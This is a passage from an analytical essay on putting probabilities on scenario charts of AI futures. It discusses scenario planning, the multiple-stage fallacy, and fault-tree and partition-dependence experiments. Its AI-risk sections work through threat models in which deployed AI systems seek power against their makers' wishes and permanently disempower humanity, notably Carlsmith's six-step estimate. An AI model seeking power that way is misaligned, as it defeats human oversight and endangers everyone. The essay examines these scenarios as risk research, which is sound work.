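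The obvious reply is to give rough ranges. A range of 5% to 40% doesn't look like a measurement, and the objection to *precise* probabilities doesn't apply to it. Millett treats probabilities as best guesses that planners should revise as events unfold. Leaving numbers out doesn't remove the guess, as the "high-probability case" in *Trajectories to 2036* shows.

The calibration problem is harder to solve, because ranges can be wrong too. Wack reproduced a major oil company's 1978 forecast of world oil demand, drawn as a band. By 1984 actual demand was far outside the band, even though the company was well respected and spent more than most on studying the future. A rough range is therefore useful only if there is some reason to think the people supplying it make their ranges wide enough, which depends on their record with comparable questions.

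### Unlikely futures and divided teams

Another worry is that managers will ignore any scenario marked 5%. Derbyshire (2017), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, cites Michael Jefferson, Shell's former chief economist, as saying that the company left probabilities off in the 1970s because they discouraged people from examining futures that seemed improbable but could have done great damage. Many practitioners therefore advise treating all scenarios as equally likely, so that the organisation prepares for each one.

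Calling scenarios "equally likely" is itself a statement about probability. In 2014 a manager at National Grid, which produces energy scenarios for the UK, said that the company applied no probabilities to them and liked to think of each as "equally plausible". *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019) points out that this arguably endorses the view that none is more likely than another.

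They make a related point about "least worst regret", a decision rule that supposedly needs no probabilities. The planner works out how much more each decision would cost in each scenario than the best decision for that scenario, then picks the decision whose largest extra cost is smallest. One far-fetched scenario can change which decision that is. A planner who leaves it out for being far-fetched has already made a judgement of likelihood. The same is true of anyone who draws a chart with four branches and omits a fifth as too unlikely.

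Millett's main reply is that managers don't treat scenarios equally, whatever the planners tell them. They favor the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect the company's culture and wishful thinking. Asking for probabilities makes them consider likely futures they would prefer to dismiss, and explain their reasons to colleagues who may disagree.

A case from NASA fits this description. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of the Johnson Space Center by González and Heracleous. In 2005 the centre's new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre linked NASA with commercial and international partners. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic,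 and at a 2006 retreat they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. They had in effect given commercial spaceflight a probability close to zero. A written figure would have been easier to challenge, though they might well have defended it. The rejected idea eventually influenced the centre's strategy, so the scenarios had some of the effect that Kahn and Wack wanted.

A 5% probability is a poor reason to ignore a scenario with a very large loss, and a manager who knows both the chance and the size of the loss can see why it deserves attention. But Jefferson worries about what managers actually do, and he could be right even if they are reasoning badly. A chart-maker could make them less likely to ignore the scenario by printing its consequences next to its probability.

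Practitioners also say that teams can usually agree on a set of plausible stories but rarely on their probabilities, so asking for numbers spoils the team spirit that the exercise is meant to build. That may be true, but agreeing that a story is plausible can hide large differences. Two members can both call a war plausible when one gives it a 5% chance and the other 50%, then discover when they set a budget that they want very different things. A range from 5% to 50% would at least show the disagreement on the chart. A team that has to carry out a plan together may still reasonably prefer goodwill to an argument over numbers.

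Millett doesn't recommend probabilities for everyone. He would use them when four conditions hold:

- The project has enough time, staff and money for the extra analysis.
- The team is comfortable with Bayesian probabilities, meaning degrees of belief that people revise as evidence arrives.
- The organisation values quantitative methods and distrusts purely qualitative reasoning.
- Its managers appreciate both the strengths and the limits of probabilities.

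All four conditions concern the people using the numbers, not how much anyone knows about the subject, so a company could meet them all and still have little basis for its estimates. Someone who publishes a chart on the web also can't check most of the conditions, because anyone could read it.

Millett's evidence is his experience of more than 100 projects. Most used a method from the research institute Battelle, and he had helped redevelop the method's software. The method takes up to 24 factors, each with two to four possible states, and gives every state a starting probability. Experts then judge how each state would affect the others, and the software adjusts the probabilities and reports which combinations come up most often. This adjustment deals with the problem in Sullivan and Feldman's grid, where the answer to one question changes the odds on another, but it doesn't show that the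 resulting numbers were accurate.

Most planners still agree with Wack. Chermack and colleagues present scenario planning as a way to manage uncertainty "without trying to predict the future". But one article in their collection combines scenarios with financial models to value an airport expansion and a mining acquisition, because stories alone often lack the detail needed to decide what to bid or when to invest.

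### A list that nobody can complete

The most fundamental objection is that dividing 100% among a list of outcomes makes sense only if the list is complete. Nobody has a complete list, because over a long period things can happen that no one has imagined. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde (2023), in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, report that Shell avoided probabilities partly for this reason. They quote John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or the price of copper twenty years ahead.

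The usual answer is a residual branch, such as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category or the "something else" scenario that Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest.

G. L. S. Shackle, a British economist who spent much of his career studying decisions under uncertainty, didn't accept this. As Derbyshire explains, Shackle objected that a planner who thinks of a new possibility must lower the probabilities of the old ones to make room for it, even though nothing about them has changed. He thought that by adding a residual, the planner merely acknowledged having no basis for thinking the list complete.

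The complaint about lowering the old probabilities seems too strong. The small tree at the start has branches for one country and for two, and it gives "anything else" a probability of 0.50. If someone later adds a branch for "exactly three countries" with a probability of 0.10, that can come entirely out of the residual, which falls to 0.40, and the other two probabilities stay the same. They have to fall only if the original residual was too small. Shackle was right that the residual's size is a guess about things nobody has thought of. The guess rests on very little evidence, but that doesn't make the probabilities meaningless.

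Derbyshire and colleagues propose to measure the shortage directly. They borrow an example about Miss Julie, who can bet on three tennis matches. In the first, she knows both players well and expects a very close match. In the second, she knows nothing about either player. In the third, she knows a professional is playing an amateur, but not which is which. She might give each player a 50% chance in all three matches, yet she could sensibly bet on the first and refuse the others.

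The three 50% figures differ in what Keynes called evidential weight. In his notation, P(h/e) is the probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e. A further piece of relevant evidence, e₁, may raise or lower that probability, but on Keynes's simplest definition it always adds weight:

EW(h/e & e₁) > EW(h/e).

Derbyshire and colleagues prefer another of his definitions, in which weight is how complete the relevant evidence is. Weight can then also fall, because a planner may learn something that reveals how much is still unknown. They would have a planning team assess, for each factor, what evidence it has, what evidence it knows is missing, and how much room there is for surprises. The team would then build its grid from the two important factors with the least complete evidence.

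This is a sensible way to choose the questions for a chart, but it doesn't answer them. A team that ranks "does China strike?" as very low in weight has learned that it knows little about a strike, but still hasn't said whether one is likely. A range is one rough way to show weight and probability together. Miss Julie might give a player a 45% to 55% chance of winning the first match and a 2% to 98% chance of winning the third.

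### Potential surprise

Shackle's own alternative was to measure disbelief. As Derbyshire describes it, planners ask how surprised they would be if an outcome happened, given how they see the world today. The answer runs from zero, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to a maximum, for one that seems impossible. Shackle saw an "essential unity" between this theory and Shell's scenarios.

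The scores don't have to sum to a fixed total. Suppose a planner would not be at all surprised by a war, a treaty or a long standoff, and scores each at zero. A colleague then suggests a fourth outcome, in which the two countries merge their AI programmes. The planner can give it any score, from zero to the maximum, without changing the first three. If the planner had instead given the first three a probability of one third each, at least one would have had to fall to give the fourth any probability. To choose between strategies, the planner finds the most arresting gain and the most arresting loss for each, considering both size and surprise, and compares those pairs.

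A planner who uses these scores loses a lot of information. Rolling a six with a fair die and rolling any other number might both score zero, because neither would surprise anyone, although the second is five times as likely. Comparing only one gain and one loss per strategy also ignores every outcome between them, so the planner can't calculate an expected loss, as the Bureau of Reclamation does for a dam.

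Shackle's surprise scores mislead most on long paths. He scored a sequence of events by its most surprising step, so ten mildly surprising steps score no higher than one. But if each step had a probability of 0.7, given the steps before it, the whole path would have a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Many AI scenarios are long sequences of this kind, so the scores would make them look much too likely.

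Derbyshire defends the theory partly as a description of how people think. He cites experiments in which added detail makes a story seem more probable, although it must make the story less probable. But if people do judge the future by plausibility, that is a reason to correct them with probabilities. Potential surprise is more useful earlier, for deciding which branches to draw. Any outcome that would surprise nobody probably belongs on the chart.

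### Emission scenarios

Climate scientists had the same argument in public. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a set of emission scenarios without probabilities. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in the journal *Nature* in 2001. He argued that policymakers needed to know how likely dangerous warming was, and that if the experts didn't estimate the odds, readers would make their own estimates.

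Many readers would treat the scenarios as equally likely, and their probability estimates would then depend on which scenarios they used. Suppose only the highest of six scenarios leads to dangerous warming. A reader who weights all six equally gets a probability of about 17%, while a reader who uses only the highest and lowest gets 50%.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Nature* the same year. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated observations, whereas future emissions depend on social and political choices that are made only once. They also argued that subjective probabilities would present what nobody knew as expert knowledge. Kaplan and Garrick define probability as a degree of belief, which doesn't require repeated observations, but this leaves open whether the experts' beliefs deserve the authority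 an official report would give them.

Emission scenarios are also hard to assign probabilities to because, as Wheatcroft and colleagues note, the IPCC works for governments, whose reaction to the scenarios affects which one comes true. Conditional probabilities avoid much of this problem. An expert can estimate emissions assuming governments keep their current policies, and again assuming they tighten them. A chart of AI and world politics needs conditional probabilities wherever its readers control which branch happens.

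The IPCC has mostly kept to Grübler and Nakicenovic's position. Its next main set of pathways had no probabilities, and its 2021 assessment attached no general likelihoods to its scenarios. But it did describe the likelihood of the highest-emission scenarios as low, given recent changes in the energy sector. By then, many researchers had spent years treating the highest pathway as "business as usual", which was close to what Schneider had feared. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained about the practice in *Nature* in 2020.

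Company reports show a similar problem. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by Wade and others of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies. The companies' assumptions varied so widely that investors struggled to compare them, so a company could pick the futures that suited it. Probabilities alone wouldn't prevent this, but a company would find it harder to plan around a convenient scenario if it had to state how likely it thought that scenario was.

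### Probabilities of an AI catastrophe

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay titled *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They argue that a government must justify restricting what people may do, and they consider three possible bases for a risk estimate that could serve as justification: past records, theory and personal judgement. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but there is no past record of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of asteroid impacts from physical theory, but there is no comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which in their view is too weak a basis for policy.

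A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't make the estimate reliable, because errors about very small probabilities are hard to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events whose true chance is 0.01%. Most likely, none will happen. But even if 1% were correct, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none (0.99¹⁰⁰), so seeing none is only weak evidence that the forecaster was a hundred times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

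Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave one of the better defences of such numbers in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), though it appeared a few months earlier and so is not a direct answer. He argued that a probability expresses a belief about a one-off event more clearly than a word like "unlikely", and that it doesn't have to show how much evidence lies behind it. For example, a fair coin and a question one knows nothing about can both get 50%. He also pointed out that some forecasters do measurably better than others on one-off questions, so their numbers must contain some information.

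Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this and still say it isn't enough to justify restricting people. But their own recommendation also depends on probability. A costly safety measure might be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is 5% and wasteful if it is one in a million. A government that adopts only policies that are worthwhile even when the risk is negligible will reject that measure, which is the right choice only if the risk is small.

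Their objection is strongest for end states such as an AI takeover, which has never happened. It is weaker for branches such as wars, treaties and thefts of technology. These have happened many times, though never over human-level AI, so forecasters have at least some history to start from.

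## What missing branches and missing numbers do to the arithmetic

Even when forecasters have past cases to start from, readers can infer the wrong odds from a chart that is missing branches or probabilities. The mistakes are arithmetical, so made-up numbers are enough to show how they arise and how large they can get.

### Missing and overlapping branches

The first node of the small tree at the start gives "one country" 0.30, "two countries" 0.20 and "anything else" 0.50. Suppose the chart-maker deletes "anything else". A reader who forgets the missing half will take the two remaining branches as the whole, and in effect divide each by their total:

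0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 and 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40.

Both probabilities have doubled. In general, if the visible branches cover a share S of the total probability, this reading multiplies each branch's probability by 1/S.

The inflation is worse at the ends of the tree. If the tree leaves out every "anything else" branch, its end states total only 0.19, so war seems to have a probability of 0.07 / 0.19, or 37%, instead of 7%.

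If either one or two countries have human-level AI, the rescaled figures give a 60% chance that it's only one. Reading 60% as the overall chance of that outcome would be a mistake. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the visible branches, so "one country" is still one and a half times as likely as "two countries".

Small gaps also compound. Suppose the branches drawn at each node cover 90% of the probability there, and every path passes through four nodes. The drawn paths then cover only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the total probability. With seven nodes, they would cover less than half. To keep 90% after four nodes, the chart-maker would have to cover about 97.4% at each. Four nodes is a realistic length, since the worked trajectories in *Trajectories to 2036* have at least four steps.

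Adding the probabilities of overlapping nodes makes the total too high. Suppose the chance of a strike on AI facilities is 20%, the chance of a world war is also 20%, and the chance of both is 10%. The chance of at least one is 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.30, not 0.40, because simple addition counts the futures with both events twice. A reader who doesn't know the overlap knows only that the chance is between 20%, if the two always occur together, and 40%, if they never do.

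An overlap can conceal a gap. Three branches of 40%, 40% and 20% add up to 100%, but if the first two overlap by 10 percentage points, the three together cover only 90% of the probability. Anyone reading a chart therefore has to check that its branches are mutually exclusive before relying on the total.

### Counting end states

Suppose a chart has eight end states and six are catastrophes. If the two good end states have a probability of 40% each, the six catastrophes have a combined probability of 20%. A reader who treats all eight end states as equally likely would put it at 75%.

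The number of boxes for an outcome mostly depends on how much detail the chart-maker gave it. *Trajectories to 2036* has at least four classes of AI catastrophe, which depend on how many clans of AIs there are and how they coordinate, but only one kind of successful alignment. The chart could equally have had one box for all the catastrophes and three for success, depending on whether the United States, China or both control the AI. Success would then have more boxes than catastrophe, though the odds of each would be the same. The Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios partly as "thought-provoking, diverse jumping-off points", so their number isn't evidence of likelihood either.

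Counting outcomes can mislead even with ordinary dice. Two dice have eleven possible totals, from 2 to 12. The five totals from 5 to 9 are fewer than half of these but come up two-thirds of the time.

The number of possible scenarios that end well or badly has no definite answer, because anyone can turn one scenario into twelve by specifying the month in which a treaty is signed. People sometimes propose such a count in online debates about AI risk, after sceptics have found a hole in a specific disaster scenario and the other side has found one in the sceptics' specific happy future. They are right that refuting one story removes only that story's share of the probability. Asking what share of the total probability ends badly also makes sense, but that is the question both sides were already trying to answer.

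Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, makes a stronger claim of this kind in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He thinks that ruin fills most of the space of outcomes, that humanity can avoid it only by a narrow course, and that it is more than 90% likely in our lifetimes. A narrow course can still be likely if somebody is steering, just as most drivers stay on the road even though roads cover little of the countryside. The share of the space that ruin fills therefore adds little support to his estimate, which has to rest on his reasons for expecting humanity to steer badly.

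### Long paths

A path can be improbable even if every step on it is likely. If each of five steps has a 70% chance, given the steps before it, the whole path has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A reader who sees five plausible steps on a chart without numbers may conclude that the whole path is plausible too.

Such a path can also be the most likely one on the chart. If each of the five nodes splits 70–30, the chart has 32 paths, and the next most likely paths each have a probability of only about 7%.

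Putting numbers on the steps of a path shows how its probability declines along the way. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. The AI he considered outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research or military strategy, and can make plans based on an understanding of what power would let it do.

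| Step, given the steps before it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that don't seek power against their makers' wishes are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
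| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Four of the six steps are more likely than not, but the six probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith advised readers to treat the figure as very tentative.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) used the same approach to estimate the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They gave the steps conditional probabilities between 16% and 95%, which multiplied to 0.4%. They argued that getting above 10% would take step probabilities that feel unreasonably high. AI has advanced so quickly since then that 0.4% now looks much too low. They may have misjudged a step or two, but some critics think the method itself pushes estimates down.

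### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass, from early "free-for-all" to "endgame", and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

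Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, someone can make almost anything look improbable, even something that later happens, by dividing it into enough stages. The article gives several causes. People revise their views too little when they imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and prefer middling probabilities. A sceptic also has a motive to add stages.

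According to the page, 2% may have been a reasonable forecast in advance, since Trump's success surprised many people, but the 25% was too low because a candidate who has already won four times is probably stronger than he first seemed.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a candidate is strong. A strong candidate passes each stage with probability 0.9, and a weak one with probability 0.1. Seen from the start, every stage has a 50% chance, so multiplying six of them gives 1.6%. But the correct calculation treats the two kinds of candidate separately:

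0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27.

The answer is 27%, about seventeen times the result of multiplying six probabilities of 50%. Winning the first stage raises the chance of winning the second from 50% to 82%. After four wins, the candidate is almost certainly strong and has an 81% chance of winning the last two. Multiplication is still valid, but every probability after the first should be much higher than 50% because it should take the earlier wins into account.

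Overlooked routes cause a different error. If O is an outcome and A is the drawn path to it, then

P(O) = P(A) + P(not A) × P(O, given not A).

If the five-step path has a probability of 17%, and the same outcome also occurs in 20% of the futures that leave the path, the outcome's total probability is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.20, or about a third. Someone who only multiplies the five steps gets about half that. Errors in the conditional probabilities can make the estimate too high or too low, but omitting routes can only make it too low.

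### The dispute over Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith anticipated both problems. He called the report's 5% a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the steps were false. For instance, somebody might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases, and in May 2022 he revised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

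In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argued that the correction was far too small. People who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will drift toward an answer of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% fell between those figures, so Soares worried that it came mostly from the format. Even a modest bias at each step matters. If the first five of Carlsmith's probabilities were each ten points higher, the product would be 12% rather than 5%.

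Soares also supplied his own numbers, getting 77% from a three-step version of the argument and 69% from the six-step version, which he filled in quickly. He got a lower answer with more steps even though he was on guard against the effect. But the gap between Soares and Carlsmith is much larger than those eight points, so most of their disagreement must be about AI rather than the format.

Carlsmith also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith deliberately kept the answers consistent across versions, so the agreement isn't an independent test.

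Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to go right. The prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should get a very low probability, and treating it as one step would only hide why. When several steps share a cause, such as whether Trump is an effective campaigner, Carlsmith would make that cause a separate step, as the calculation with strong and weak candidates does. Carlsmith also doubted that other routes account for more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If that is right, and the six probabilities are too, the true figure is at most about double their product.

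Soares pointed out that one can divide survival into steps as easily as catastrophe. In one example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. If those have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which weren't Soares's own estimates, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three, so this calculation leaves out some routes to survival too. The products for survival and catastrophe are then both lower bounds. At face value, they put the chance of catastrophe between 5% and 77.5%, a range too wide to be very informative.

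A calculation that covers only one route to catastrophe can leave out most of the risk. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the risk that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, by multiplying the probabilities of five steps (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8). Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the calculation omitted people misusing an obedient AI, humans gradually losing power to AI competitors, and dangers nobody has thought of. But Bentham's Bulldog had given misuse a separate probability of about 8%. If the misalignment and misuse risks don't overlap, they total over 10%, about four times the 2.6%.

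Bentham's Bulldog answered the charge of fallacy by saying each step was explicitly conditional on the ones before. Harms didn't think this was enough, and showed how the same method could produce an alarming answer. If humanity must survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and someone puts the chance of surviving each year at 99%, the chance of disaster within the century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The multiplication is correct, but a world that has survived for decades has probably solved much of the problem, so its chance of surviving each later year should be above 99%. The method can make either survival or disaster look unlikely, depending on which one someone divides into steps.

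In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman defended the method after Yudkowsky used Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of later revival) as an especially bad example. Kaufman had used conditional probabilities and saw only one serious route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he wasn't adding stages to get a low answer. He admitted that his first attempt had too many "other" categories, which alone made failure 75% likely. Anyone who adds "anything else" to every node of a chart could make the same mistake.

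Kaufman also pointed out that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of visitors who complete each step toward a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the total. But businesses can count the visitors at each step and correct their estimates, which nobody can do for the steps to an AI catastrophe. Multiplying steps still makes an estimate easier to criticise, but on a chart of AI futures the product should be read as the probability of one path, with the other routes added separately.

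### Decisions without weights

A chart without probabilities can still help people find options. *Trajectories to 2036* shows a point at which the United States, if it leads without conflict, could invite China to share the technology. A government can start preparing that offer without knowing how likely it is to reach that point.

A chart without probabilities can also be used to check whether a plan holds up in every branch. The UK government designed its scenarios for this purpose, and left new policies out of them so that officials could test their own. If one plan does at least as well as its rivals in every drawn future, it is the best choice for those futures, whatever their probabilities. But the check doesn't cover futures missing from the chart. Suppose the drawn paths cover 66% of the probability, and a plan gains 1 in each of them but loses 3 everywhere else. Its average result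 is a loss, 0.66 × 1 − 0.34 × 3 = −0.36.

Few plans for AI do best in every branch. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a conflict between control and distribution. Restricting access to the most advanced models could reduce some dangers but worsen others, such as the concentration of power, which require spreading AI more widely. A chart that includes both kinds of danger helps a planner who had thought about only one of them see the conflict.

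When a policy helps in one future and hurts in another, judging it requires the probability of each. Suppose a restriction prevents 60 units of harm in a future with widespread misuse, adds 40 units in a future where a small group seizes power, and makes no difference in any other. If the probabilities of those two futures are p and q, the restriction does more good than harm when 60p > 40q, which means p must be more than two-thirds of q. The restriction is therefore worthwhile if each future has a 10% probability, but not if misuse has 5% and a seizure of power has 20%.

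A planner who is confident that misuse is at least as likely as a seizure of power already has an answer, even if both estimates are very rough. Convergence Analysis, an AI risk research group, recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, partly because neither experts nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably. Planners can use scenarios to eliminate plans that fail badly in several futures, but choosing among the rest usually requires at least a rough comparison of the odds.

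Costs raise the same difficulty. If a safety programme costs $1 billion and would prevent a $20 billion loss in one branch, it pays for itself only if that branch has a probability above 5%. If the chart gives no probabilities, an official can see what the programme is for but can't judge whether it is worth buying.

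## Experiments on incomplete trees and imagined futures

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people forget the branches missing from a diagram. They have also studied how a detailed story changes people's estimates, and whether forecasters can learn to imagine many futures without believing too much in all of them.

### A car that won't start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams of what can stop a car from starting, each with four to eight branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) repeats the main figures.

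The researchers divided college students into three groups. One group saw a full tree, which had six named causes and a residual branch, "all other problems". The other two groups each saw a tree with three of the named causes removed. The students then imagined 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start, and divided the delays among the branches of their tree. The table gives their average answers.

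| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Tree without starting, ignition or mischief (29) | Tree without battery, fuel or engine (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief, such as vandalism | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
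| *What "all other problems" should have been* | | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

The bottom row adds up the full-tree answers for the causes that each shorter tree left out. In the middle column, for example, starting, ignition and mischief problems belong under "all other problems", so that branch should get 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8%, but the students gave it 14.0%.

That is almost what they would have given it if they had forgotten the missing causes completely. Someone who drops the three causes and scales up the other four to total 100% would raise "battery" from 26.4% to 43.2% and "all other problems" from 7.8% to 12.8%. The students' averages were 43.2% and 14.0%. The group with the other short tree did slightly better. They gave "all other problems" 22.7%, about a seventh of the way from the 16.7% expected if they had forgotten the missing causes completely to the 61.1% expected if they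 had fully corrected for them.

The "should have been" figures come from other students' estimates, not repair-shop records, so they show that the groups were inconsistent with each other but not which group was closer to the truth. The 7.8% that students gave "all other problems" on the full tree may also have been too low, since even the full tree leaves out some problems.

A second study found the same pattern, and people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures of all kinds were less common. If this carries over to charts of world politics, a chart that omits several routes to war could lead readers to think that the routes it shows account for most of the danger, and that the total danger is smaller than they would otherwise have thought.

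The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and gave "all other problems" 6.0%. Sixteen saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches and gave it 21.5%, when they should have given it 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as everyone else. That seems a bit harsh, because the mechanics got about halfway to the right figure, while the students with the same tree got less than a third of the way. These groups are small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar result from a later experiment. People who knew more about the subject still allowed too little for the missing causes, but they were more accurate than people who knew less.

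Expertise therefore seems to help somewhat with cars, but it might help less with AI. A mechanic has seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start, while nobody has seen a rivalry between states with human-level AI.

### Why people overlook what is missing

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility.

Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A cause that isn't on the page is harder to think of, so it seems rarer. Availability also distorts how people judge causes of death. In one set of studies, students and members of the League of Women Voters thought homicide killed about as many Americans as stroke did, when stroke killed about 11 times as many. Slovic and colleagues also quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood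 plains could not picture a flood larger than those they had experienced. Most of the end states on an AI chart are also hard to picture because they are outside people's experience.

Ambiguity means it isn't clear which causes belong under each branch. A driver might put a worn-out starter motor under "battery" if the tree has no branch for the starting system. Estimates for the visible branches then rise because people have moved some of the missing causes into them, not because they have forgotten those causes.

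The credibility explanation is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. This trust is often sensible. The students' instructions called the named causes "major", so the students had some reason to think that anything left out was minor. But the researchers had removed causes that other students blamed for 39% of failures in one case and 53% in the other. Readers of an AI chart may similarly assume that it shows the most likely branches, even if its author chose them for their impact or to keep the chart readable.

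The instructions also warned that the named causes "probably don't cover all possibilities", and every tree had a residual branch. The students still gave the missing causes far too little probability, even though they had a warning like the one in *Trajectories to 2036* and an "anything else" branch, which that chart lacks. Including a residual branch apparently doesn't make readers assign enough probability to it.

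### Splitting branches

A chart-maker can also make an outcome seem more important by splitting it into more branches. When Fischhoff and colleagues presented one cause as two separate branches, people gave the two together more weight than they had given the original branch. Adding detail to the tree without splitting its main branches made little difference.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general explanation. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for its alternative, then

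judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If someone describes A as two parts, A₁ and A₂, the parts usually have more support together than A had as a whole, and never less:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

For example, suppose "war" has a support of 2 and "no war" has 8, which makes the judged probability of war 20%. If a chart-maker replaces "war" with "a war that starts with a strike on AI facilities" and "a war that starts some other way", each with a support of 1.5, the probability of war rises to 3 / (3 + 8), or 27%. If the chart-maker instead keeps "war" as one branch and splits "no war" into a treaty, a standoff and a slow thaw, with a total support of 12, the probability of war falls to 2 / (2 + 12), or 14%. These numbers are invented, but judged probabilities moved in these directions in the experiments Tversky and Koehler report.

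The car experiment fits the theory well. The full tree split all causes other than battery, fuel and engine trouble into four branches, and students gave these a total of 46.8%. A shorter tree grouped the same causes as "all other problems", and students gave that branch 14.0%, so splitting it up more than tripled its share. Tversky and Koehler found that this kind of effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies than when they estimate probabilities, but the students were already estimating frequencies, as numbers of delays out of 100.

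A chart could list a few examples under a residual branch such as "anything else", including three countries reaching human-level AI together, or none reaching it at all. Based on support theory, readers would probably then judge that branch more likely. Their new estimate wouldn't necessarily be right, because the theory describes how people's answers change with the wording, not which wording gives the best answer. When people give the parts more total probability than the whole, they may have overestimated the parts or underestimated the whole.

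### Drifting toward equal shares

The number of branches affects people's estimates even without vivid descriptions. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) showed that people's estimates drift toward equal shares for whatever events are listed. Fox and Clemen suspect that people start by giving every listed event the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Psychologists call this effect partition dependence, because the estimates depend on how the possibilities are partitioned, or divided.

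A simple formula captures the idea. If a chart has K branches, and a person would give a branch the probability b without any influence from the list, then

judged probability = w × (1/K) + (1 − w) × b,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the person drifts toward equal shares. Suppose w is one third and the person really believes that war has a 10% chance.

| How the chart divides the future | Judged probability of war |
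|---|---|
| Eight outcomes, one of which is war | 11% |
| War, or no war | 23% |
| Four kinds of war, or no war | 33% |

The person's beliefs about war are the same in all three rows. A chart with several boxes for catastrophe and one for success, like *Trajectories to 2036*, could therefore make catastrophe seem more likely even to readers who never consciously count the boxes.

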